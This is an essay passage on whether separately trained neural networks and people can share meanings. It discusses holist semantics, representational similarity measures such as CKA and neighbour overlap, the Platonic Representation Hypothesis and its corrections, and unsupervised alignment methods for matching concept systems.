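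Fodor and Lepore responded that Churchland had answered a different question. In the space of faces, a dimension stands for a property such as the width of a nose. In the spaces that Laakso and Cottrell compared, a dimension is a neuron, and a position on it is how active the neuron is. Fodor and Lepore compare showing that networks with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states to explaining how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers. They say this is worth doing but has nothing in particular to do with meaning. A theory on which similar activations have similar contents needs an argument for that link, and they found none in Churchland.

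In their example, my concept of a rock has a position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same position on all three, but you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of rocks still seem very different.

This is a good objection to Churchland's remark that we can compare two spaces by finding a matching shape inside each, but it doesn't work against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances across the whole of each space. If you think rocks are livelier than turtles, your point for rocks will be further from the point for pebbles on a dead planet, or closer to the point for mice, than mine is, and the correlation will fall. Shea makes a related reply. Fodor and Lepore assume, as Churchland once did, that each neuron adds a dimension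 of meaning. Without that assumption, an extra neuron need not change what any state means. Shea takes clusters of nearby points to be the units that carry content, and networks of different sizes can form the same clusters.

Their main complaint is harder to answer, and the sequential networks, which received no information about light, illustrate it. If we gave one of them a new red card and numbered it 150, in the middle of the yellows, it would presumably classify the card as yellow. If its internal states stand for anything, they stand for ranges of positions in a list. Yet in the first experiment they resembled the states of networks that did respond to light, though less closely than the states of those networks resembled each other. The measure compares how networks arrange their states, and two networks can arrange them similarly even when the states are about different things.

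Churchland can reply that the causal half of his theory separates the two kinds of network. But that brings back Fodor and Lepore's question about "furry" and "dog": if causes determine what the states are about, what do the distances add? A holist might answer that they capture how one concept resembles another, for example that orange is more like red than like blue. That seems right, but it means that distance supplements reference rather than replacing it.

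Distance between activations also differs from inferential role. A state's role is a matter of what follows from it, which in a network depends on what the next layer does with it. If the layer after network A takes input only from neuron 1, it will treat red and yellow exactly alike, although they are 0.25 apart. Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives equal distances equal weight wherever they occur. Shea suggests measuring distances by the difference they make to the next layer, which would bring the measure closer to inferential role.

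### How similar is similar enough?

Even if closeness of activation were closeness of meaning, Ruth and Omar would need to know how close is close enough, and the measure does not provide a threshold. It also gives a single figure for the whole space. With 627 samples there are 196,251 distances, and each sample is involved in only 626 of them, or about 0.3%. Two networks could therefore place one sample in completely different regions and still have a correlation near 1. If that sample were a concept, the networks would appear to agree about everything while meaning quite different things by one word. The measure can also understate similarity. Shea points out that two networks would get a low score if their clusters had the same contents but were arranged differently.

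Similarity of meaning, unlike sameness, is not transitive, whatever threshold we set. Suppose a correlation of 0.8 is enough for understanding. If network A has a correlation of 0.8 with network B, and B has 0.8 with network C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28. A would then understand B, and B would understand C, but A would not understand C. This is not absurd, since chains of dialects behave the same way. But it means that a group of speakers may have no single meaning that they all approximately share.

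The experiment also made it easier for the networks to match by giving them all the same samples. Fodor and Lepore's worry, which philosophers call the collateral information problem, was about people with different histories. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Churchland's defenders cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve it. Shea reports a similar objection from Calvo Garzón that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their states differently. Experiments can measure how much the arrangements differ, which matters more than whether they match perfectly. But if one person has a concept that the other lacks, as with Guadalajara, there is no second point to measure.

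Comparison by distances has since become a standard tool in neuroscience, where researchers have no list of which brain cell corresponds to which unit in a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it to get round that problem. According to Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, a table of distances leaves out what individual neurons do. This makes the comparison possible, but it also means that a good match shows less than it seems to. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that some contradictory findings about brains and image-recognition networks could come from reading a match as evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers now have many rival measures, and *Mind over metrics*, a commentary in The Transmitter, complains that the field has not settled what it means for two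 neural systems to be alike.

Fodor and Lepore were wrong, though, if they thought that talk of similar contents makes no sense unless people sometimes have identical ones. Shea replies that a holist can say what identical contents would be, a correlation of 1 in Laakso and Cottrell's terms, while holding that they never occur in practice. He says two networks could reach that correlation if they had the same architecture and starting weights and were trained on the same samples in the same order. Nobody can arrange that for Ruth and Omar, but an engineer can produce two identical language models by copying the file.

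## Independently trained models: do their representations converge?

Most models come from separate training runs, often on different data. Whether such models can share meanings depends partly on whether training arranges their representations in similar ways. Many researchers think it does, and that the arrangements become more alike as models improve.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

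Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in AI models are converging, even across models trained on different kinds of data. As vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues conjecture that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. On this hypothesis, a photograph of a squirrel and a sentence about one both reflect the same world, so networks trained on images and networks trained on text should arrive at similar representations of it.

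"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why models' representations might converge. A network that must do many tasks well has fewer workable solutions than a network with one task, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. These arguments do not require two models to be trained on the same data, but they assume that the data reflect the same world.

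To test the idea, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. They then checked whether the images were arranged in one space as their captions were in the other. Laakso and Cottrell compared their colour networks in much the same way, but those networks received the same samples. In Huh and colleagues' test, the two models' inputs were connected only in that each caption described its image.

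### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, which is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one model, and N_Y(i) is the same for the other model, then for n items:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Suppose that k is 3, and that the nearest neighbours of "squirrel" are "chipmunk", "rabbit" and "hamster" in one model and "chipmunk", "rabbit" and "acorn" in the other. The overlap for "squirrel" is 2/3. The score is the average overlap across all items. It depends on which items are close, but not on how close they are.

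Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the items at once. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each dimension of one model's vectors, and let Y be the same for the other model. After subtracting each column's average:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a table. XᵀY has an entry for each pairing of a column from X with a column from Y, and the entry is far from 0 when the two columns rise and fall together. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change CKA, so the two rotated colour networks would score 1.

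### Why wide models look alike

A similarity score means little unless we know what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for CKA this baseline depends on the models' width, the number of dimensions in their vectors.

Suppose that two models have nothing to do with each other, and that each produces vectors of d random, independent numbers with a variance of 1. For n inputs, the expected value of ‖XᵀY‖², once we divide XᵀY by n − 1 to turn it into a table of covariances, is

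d² / (n − 1)

Two unrelated models score above 0 because chance makes each of the table's d² entries slightly positive or negative, and squaring turns these small errors into positive numbers that add up. With n = 10,241 inputs and d = 512 dimensions, the total is 512² / 10,240 = 25.6. The denominator of the CKA formula, scaled in the same way, is roughly 512 + 25.6 = 537.6, so the models score about 25.6 / 537.6, or 0.048. In general, the chance score in this idealised case is about d / (n − 1 + d).

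The neighbour overlap expected by chance, by contrast, does not depend on width. Each item has 10,240 possible neighbours. If the two models' lists of ten neighbours are unrelated, each item on one list has a 10 in 10,240 chance of being on the other. The expected overlap is therefore k / (n − 1), or about 0.001.

| Inputs | Width | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
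| 10,241 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10,241 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

The dimensions of real models are correlated, so their chance scores will usually be lower than the table suggests. But the test of the Platonic hypothesis used 1,024 inputs, and its models had between about 200 and 8,000 dimensions. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA scores would rise with size even if they had learned nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by passing the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, whose CKA rose with width. They also proved that if two models share any structure, however little, their CKA approaches 1 as they get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

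### Picking the best pair of layers

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For two 12-layer models this is the best of 144 scores, and for two 32-layer models the best of 1,024. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In a simulation with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found higher best scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

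### Shuffling the pairs

The correction works for any similarity measure. It compares the real score with the scores the same two models get when their items no longer match.

1. Calculate the score s with each image paired with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the squirrel photograph might now go with a sentence about a cathedral, and calculate the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
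3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)). A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Shuffling changes only the match between the two models, so width inflates the shuffled scores as much as the real one. If two wide models have a CKA of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

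If a researcher reports the score for the best pair of layers, the shuffled scores have to be chosen the same way. For each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues reorder the captions identically at every layer, compare all pairs of layers, and keep the highest score. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best would leave the result somewhat inflated.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test on 204 pairs of models, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model.

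| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that reduces bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues calculated Procrustes distance for a smaller group of models. This is the gap that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, it takes account of the whole arrangement and loses most of its trend, while neighbour overlap keeps its trend almost unchanged. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

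The correction removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows as models improve. All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, however, so the models share some global structure. The remaining CKA trend of 0.45 is not negligible, although the bias-reducing formula leaves no trend.

Gröger and colleagues also compared distances between near neighbours, using a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, and found that agreement between models fell to chance. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's work on relations. The test of distances is weaker than the rest of their evidence, because at the narrowest setting almost every item in any model probably counts as similar only to itself, which leaves hardly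 anything to compare.

### Which ten neighbours?

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarser than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. If it contains only a few pictures of cars, those will be the neighbours of any car in both models, because nothing closer exists. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

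Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection and compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model:

| Items to choose neighbours from | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The overlap of 0.135 was already modest, since the models shared between one and two of every ten neighbours. With 15 million items they shared fewer than one in a hundred, which is still far above the chance rate of less than one in a million. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbour list grow with the collection, so that it always held the nearest 1%.

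They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They interpret both the global agreement that shuffling reduces and the local agreement that it leaves intact as signs of the same coarse overlap. They also found that the trend with ability levels off for more recent language models, and that the match worsens when an image has several valid captions.

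When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection for pairs of models that learn from the same kind of data, their representations still agreed. So two separately trained language models probably share finer distinctions than a language model and a vision model do.

### Shared links, different lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the idea that agreement is only local. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA both because it is local and because it ignores distances. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a measure that is meant to be global but, like neighbour overlap, ignores distances.

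Imagine connecting 1,024 towns with the shortest possible total length of road. The result is called a minimum spanning tree, and it has 1,023 roads. You can build it by repeatedly adding the shortest road that joins two groups of towns not yet connected. You and colleagues build such a tree for each model, with items as towns, and calculate the share of roads that the two trees have in common:

tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

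For the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance after shuffling, and it generally rose with the models' ability. They conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally. But the tree is partly a local measure, because at least 512 of its 1,023 edges link nearest neighbours. The edge from each point to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, and at most two points can share such an edge. This helps explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap rank the pairs of models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

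Their work on distances is more informative. For each link that the two models share, they compare its length in both, after putting the two spaces on a common scale. The link then counts for

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the two lengths and τ sets how strict the comparison is (this τ is unrelated to the threshold in the shuffling method). The table shows what a link counts for if one model makes it 10% longer than the other does, and how much of the original agreement the models kept.

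| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement falls at nearly the same rate for neighbours and for trees, so whether a measure uses distances seems to matter more than whether it is local. Agreement also rises less steeply with ability as the comparison gets stricter. But the strict settings are very strict, and the figures are roughly what one would expect if the models' distances typically differed by 10% to 20%, which many people would call fairly close. That closeness may be unremarkable, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most distances are similar anyway.

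### Models trained on different languages

Models trained on different languages provide a test closer to the philosophical question, because they are of the same kind but share no vocabulary. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compares three BERT models, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. One was trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences.

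The axes of each model's embedding space are arbitrary, so Zada and colleagues used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model's embeddings onto another's, then tested it on the other half. The correlation between the rotated embeddings and the other model's embeddings, minus the correlation for untrained models, was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French matched each other better than either matched Chinese.

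These correlations are low, though they may understate the similarity, since 825 sentences are few for fitting a rotation in hundreds of dimensions. Even so, the models learned from different languages, and a rotation fitted to some sentences also worked to a degree on held-out sentences. That would be hard to explain if the models shared only their design.

People show something similar. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, analysed brain scans of 227 people who listened to Chinese, English or French. Parts of a story that produced very different brain activity in speakers of one language also tended to do so in speakers of another. The agreement was weakest in areas that handle sensation and movement and strongest in areas that combine information. Zada and colleagues, also using brain scans, found that a method for predicting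 brain activity from English text worked on French and Chinese listeners. The studies are not fully independent, because both used recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*.

### Similar shape, different coordinates

Two models can arrange their representations similarly without being able to use each other's. In colour network A, the rule "neuron 1 is above 0.75" picks out blue. Network B has the same distances between its colours, but its neuron 1 never rises above 0.40, so the rule never picks out blue. The rule works in B only after someone rotates B's space back to match A's.

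In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use *similarity* to mean that representations have the same shape and *alignment* to mean that they have the same coordinates. When representations are aligned, a rule for reading information from a model's activations in one language also works in another without adjustment.

Their theory is based on how the data are generated. They invented pairs of languages in which a hidden symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on down to a sentence of 16 tokens. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and vocabulary lower down. Two sentences are translations of each other if they have the same symbols at the upper levels. The best way to predict the next token is to infer the hidden symbols from the tokens so far, then work back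 down to the next token. If a network does this layer by layer, its middle layers will represent the shared symbols, and translations will have the most similar representations there.

Small transformers trained on these languages behaved this way. Similarity peaked in the middle layers and was stronger for languages that shared more levels. It also appeared between two transformers trained separately, one on each language.

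Doshi and colleagues tested whether a model's representations of two languages aligned by training a simple classifier to read a shared symbol from the model's activations in one language and testing it on the other. The classifier did poorly when the model had learned from both languages but never from sentences that mixed them, however many sentences the model had seen. It did well when the training data contained enough mixed sentences. The amount of data the model needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed material, so if that share falls from 10% to 1%, the model needs about ten times as many sentences.

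Most similarity measures cannot detect alignment, which matters for claims about shared meaning. For example, high neighbour overlap between a model's English and French representations shows that they have a similar shape, but not that the model can apply what it learned about "squirrel" to "écureuil".

### Shared role, similar meaning or shared data?

It is easiest to argue that models share inferential roles on Piantadosi and Hill's view that a word's role consists of relations between a system's internal states. Neighbour lists record some of those relations. If two models both place "squirrel" near "chipmunk" and "hamster" and far from "cathedral", the word has part of its role in common across them, even though nobody designed the models to match.

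Some research also compares what models do with their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors for the remaining words onto another's, even between language and vision models. This comparison is closer to inferential role than comparing distances between representations, because it concerns what an internal state leads to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict how an environment will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one model's representations to the other's preserved the ability to plan.

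But the closeness of two words' vectors doesn't show how the words are used in inference. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so models tend to give them similar vectors, yet "The soup is hot" implies that the soup is not cold. Closeness also works in both directions, while "squirrel" implies "animal" but not the reverse. A tendency to produce a word isn't an inference either, since a model may follow "squirrel" with "nut" without concluding that squirrels are nuts. And a holist who identifies a word's meaning with its total role would require complete agreement between two models before saying they mean the same thing by it, which no pair of separately trained models approaches. Researchers would have to test for role in this strict sense through the models' answers.

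The case for similar meaning is stronger. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, neighbour overlap can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and shuffling also shows whether the result is better than chance. Fixing the level of detail partly answers Goodman's complaint that everything is similar in some respect. The same two models have an overlap of 0.135 or 0.008 depending on how many items the researcher includes, so the question of how similar their meanings are has an answer only once that level is set. A vision model and a language model agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but they hardly agree at all on fine distinctions.

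Ruth and Omar may be similar. They agree that dogs are animals and pets, and their ideas about breeds may differ a good deal without making the phone call harder to understand. This fits the view that ordinary communication needs agreement at a coarse level. But that view doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, and it doesn't help with "Bury the dead", where a fine distinction mattered.

A sceptic can reply that neighbour overlap shows only that the models learned from related data. Captions describe pictures, encyclopedias in different languages describe the same things, and some of the vision models in these tests had learned from captions as well as images. Doshi and colleagues propose a theory that makes this argument precise. In their experiments with invented languages, similar shapes arise because two sets of data share a hidden structure, and similarity is weaker when a model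 sees little of one language. Nothing in these languages refers to anything, so similar shapes can't show that two models represent the same world, or any world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so models alone are unlikely to explain the match. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what models are supposed to be converging to.

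*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem about reference, the disjunction problem. Suppose that both cats and small dogs seen at dusk cause a certain state in a model. The state could mean *cat*, in which case the model is wrong about the dogs, or *cat or small dog at dusk*, in which case it is right. If another model responds in the same way, their agreement does not help us choose between these meanings. The paper recommends reading the Platonic hypothesis more modestly, as a claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

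The sceptic is probably right that the similarity comes from shared training data, but that is compatible with similar meaning. Ruth and Omar also learned "dog" from overlapping experience, in a community that uses the word in similar ways, and nobody concludes that they share only their data. On a distributional theory, shared meaning consists of shared patterns in the data. The objection succeeds against a theory on which meaning requires reference, since two models could then have similarly shaped representations and refer to different things, or to nothing.

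The people who paired the photographs with captions, or the sentences with translations, already knew that the paired items had similar content. So none of these comparisons can by itself establish which word in one model means the same as "squirrel" in the other.

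## Matching two concept systems by their internal relations alone

Suppose we know how far apart Ruth's concepts are from one another, and how far apart Omar's are, but his have no labels. If the distances alone are enough to work out which of his concepts corresponds to her concept of a dog, and likewise for the others, a holist can say which concepts correspond without first assuming that any of them have the same content.

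### Three concepts, six matchings

Suppose Ruth's concepts of a dog and a cat are 1 apart, those of a cat and a fish are 2 apart, and those of a dog and a fish are 2.5 apart. Omar has three concepts, X, Y and Z. X and Z are 1 apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Y are 2.5 apart. Ruth's concepts can be matched one-to-one with Omar's in six ways. The score for each matching is the sum of the squared differences between Ruth's three distances and the corresponding distances for Omar.

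| Dog | Cat | Fish | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Y | 0 |
| Z | X | Y | 0.5 |
| Y | Z | X | 2 |
| Y | X | Z | 3.5 |
| Z | Y | X | 3.5 |
| X | Y | Z | 4.5 |

Only the matching in the top row fits perfectly, so X is Omar's concept of a dog. But if all three distances were 2 in both systems, every matching would fit perfectly, and nothing would favour one over another. With distances of 1, 2 and 2, two matchings would fit perfectly.

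This calculation bears on the charge that similarity of meaning is circular because it presupposes shared contents. It used only numbers from inside each system, and no step required deciding whether any of Ruth's beliefs has the same content as any of Omar's. Unlike Laakso and Cottrell's measure, it also didn't need shared samples to pair the items. The only remaining assumption is that the numbers measure the same relation, similarity, in both people.

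In real systems, the distances never agree exactly, so a wrong matching might fit better than the right one. The best-fitting matching may also be hard to find, because the number of possible matchings grows very quickly, from six for three concepts to 3,628,800 for ten and over a trillion for fifteen.

### Larger systems are easier to match

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) set out to rebut Fodor's circularity charge in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. They built a small network called ABSURDIST, which takes a table of the distances between concepts in each of two systems and tries to match the concepts of one system to those of the other.

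1. The network has a unit for every possible pair, such as Ruth's *dog* with Omar's X. Each unit's activation lies between 0 and 1 and starts near 0.5.
2. A pair gains support if its two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts that the network is also pairing. For a concept q in one system and x in the other, the support is R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) · C(r, y) / (k − 1). The sum runs over all the other pairs (r, y), D is a distance, C is the activation of a pair's unit, and k is the size of the smaller system.
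3. A pair loses support, by an amount I, when rival pairs such as *dog* with Y are active.
4. The network raises or lowers each activation according to 0.4R − 0.6I, and repeats this 4,000 times. Pairs that end above 0.55 count as matches.

In their tests, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, copied them, and moved each copy slightly. The table shows how often the network then matched every point to its copy.

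| Points in each system | Noise of 0.3% | Noise of 0.6% | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 50% | 23% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 74% | | 0.8% |
| 15 | 92% | 17% | under one in a trillion |

Larger systems aren't necessarily harder to match, because each added point gives the others another distance that helps identify them. The two systems can differ in size. The network found a pattern of three points inside a system of seven. It also left a concept unmatched when the other system had nothing like it, as might happen if Ruth knew about truffles and Omar didn't.

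These results show that the method can work, but the noise was tiny. Noise of 0.6%, presumably 6 units on a scale of 1,000, made most attempts with fifteen points fail. Distances in separately trained models probably differ by far more than that.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) used real data to build three systems of concepts, one each from a very large text collection, about nine million labelled images, and two million short sound clips. In each system, two concepts are close if they tend to occur in similar contexts. For example, *fox* and *rabbit* might be close in the text system because the words appear in similar passages, and in the image system because the animals appear in similar scenes.

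Roads and Love did not search for the best matching. They generated up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, from entirely wrong to nearly right, and checked whether the more accurate ones also fitted better. For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and fit rose with the number of concepts:

| Concepts | Correlation between accuracy and fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
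| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

The distances contain a strong signal, but the matching that fits them best can still be wrong. Roads and Love rated each comparison on a scale from 0, where every wrong matching fits better than the right one, to 1, where none does. Their comparison of text and images, with 59 concepts, scored 0.945. If the scale is a simple proportion, about one in eighteen of the wrong matchings they sampled fit better than the right one, and a search for the best fit would probably choose one of those.

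Mismatches would tend to be between similar concepts. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as *pear* and *apple*, worsened the fit by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for a swap like *pear* and *violin*. Distances therefore identify a concept's broad category much more reliably than the concept itself. The image system also relied partly on language, because people or machines had labelled the pictures with words, but Roads and Love report that the match remained fairly strong when they worked from pixels instead.

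### A similar correlation, a very different matching

A search for the best matching can succeed where the distances are precise enough. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and language models judge the differences between 93 colours. The human ratings of how different pairs of colours look came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, with each colour given as a hex code.

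Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, extends the calculation for Ruth and Omar by allowing partial matches. In its usual form it looks for the table Γ that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l)

D and D′ are the distances in the two systems, and Γ(i, k) is the probability that colour i in one corresponds to colour k in the other. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the result with the lowest total. They used the colour names only afterwards, to check the answer. The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision.

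| | Correlation, with colours paired in advance | Colours matched correctly, with no pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Chance accuracy is 1.08%. LAB and RGB, two standard ways of describing colours by three numbers, provide a check that GPT-4 wasn't just doing arithmetic on the colour codes. GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, but the search recovers nearly all the colours from GPT-4 and almost none from LAB, so matching is a much more demanding test than the correlations Laakso and Cottrell used.

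The result for colour-blind people raises a difficulty for holists, however. People with and without colour blindness regularly discuss traffic lights and ripe tomatoes and understand each other's colour words. They could not do this if understanding required their similarity judgements to match. They can because they share a language and a world of coloured things.

### Translating without a dictionary

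The same idea can produce translations. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, started with word vectors trained separately on the Wikipedia of each language. For English and Spanish, the method works as follows:

1. A rotation turns the cloud of English vectors, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell rotated English vectors from Spanish ones. Training adjusts the rotation to make this as hard as possible. Since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, it can succeed only if the two clouds already have similar shapes.
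2. The researchers take frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary, and calculate the rotation that best aligns them.
3. Each English word's translation is the closest Spanish word, after a correction for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to a great many others.

They tested 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 possible answers for each word, and compared the results with those from a rotation fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 words.

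| From English to | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For the closely related languages, matching by shape alone worked as well as using a dictionary. For Russian and Chinese the dictionary helped, but accuracy stayed low even with it, so much of the error comes from the clouds of word vectors themselves. Either their shapes differ too much for any rotation to align them, or the vectors capture the words' use poorly.

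The training text also matters. The method found the right translation between English and Italian 66.2% of the time with vectors trained on Wikipedia and 45.1% with vectors trained on text crawled from the web. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the text and suspect that Wikipedias in different languages have unusually similar patterns of words. If so, the method's accuracy with Wikipedia vectors partly reflects similarities in how people write encyclopedias.

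*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can find passages with similar content. Its system, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's. It trains on a million passages for each model, and the two sets have no passage in common. As in the work on words, discriminators push the translated vectors to look like real ones. Training also requires that a vector translated there and back return to its starting point, and that translated vectors keep their relations to one another. Removing any of these parts reduced accuracy to 0%.

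To test a translation, they checked whether the closest vector in the other model belonged to the same passage. Some of their models shared a base network, and the vectors of those models were so similar that they nearly always matched without translation. The table therefore covers only models with different bases.

| Test | Right passage came first |
|---|---|
| New passages from the same source, 8,192 to choose from | 82–100% |
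| Tweets, 800 to choose from | 53–100% |
| Medical records, 8,192 to choose from | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 0–72% |
| One pair of models, with only 10,000 vectors from one of them | 1% |

With 50,000 vectors, the last figure rose to 81%. Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov-Wasserstein matching and several related methods on batches of 8,192 passages. These methods had an easier task, because both models had processed the same passages, but they still got 0% right for models with different bases. Since vec2vec could translate between these models, their spaces share enough structure to allow translation, and the simpler methods failed to find it.

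Finding the right mapping was unreliable even for vec2vec. When Jha and colleagues trained it fifteen times on one pair of models with different bases, only three runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, and their main results used the best of several runs. They could identify a good run by checking it against paired passages, but someone with only the two sets of vectors would need another sign of success. For words, Conneau and colleagues used the average closeness between each word and its supposed translation, which tracked accuracy well. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has the same goal as vec2vec but uses linear transformations, a simpler kind of mapping.

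### Symmetry

Even with exact distances and a perfect search, more than one matching fits a symmetrical system perfectly. Suppose Ruth's concepts of north, east, south and west lie at the corners of a square, and so do Omar's. Eight matchings preserve all the distances, because a square can be turned to four positions and flipped over in each. If Omar uses "north" to mean south and "west" to mean east, comparing the distances won't show it.

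Relations can distinguish two concepts even when both have the same set of distances to the other concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky constructed a system of five points in which two points had the same four distances to the others, in a different order. The ABSURDIST algorithm still distinguished them every time because it works out all the matches together. Once it has matched a third point, it can use the two points' different distances to that point to tell them apart. The method fails only if the whole system has a symmetry, which is unlikely in a large, irregular vocabulary.

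Colour is a good test because philosophers have long wondered whether someone could see red wherever others see green, with every similarity between colours preserved. If human similarity judgements had that symmetry, the search could not have distinguished the reversed matching from the correct one. GPT-4's 91.4% success rate suggests that they lack it, at least for these 93 colours.

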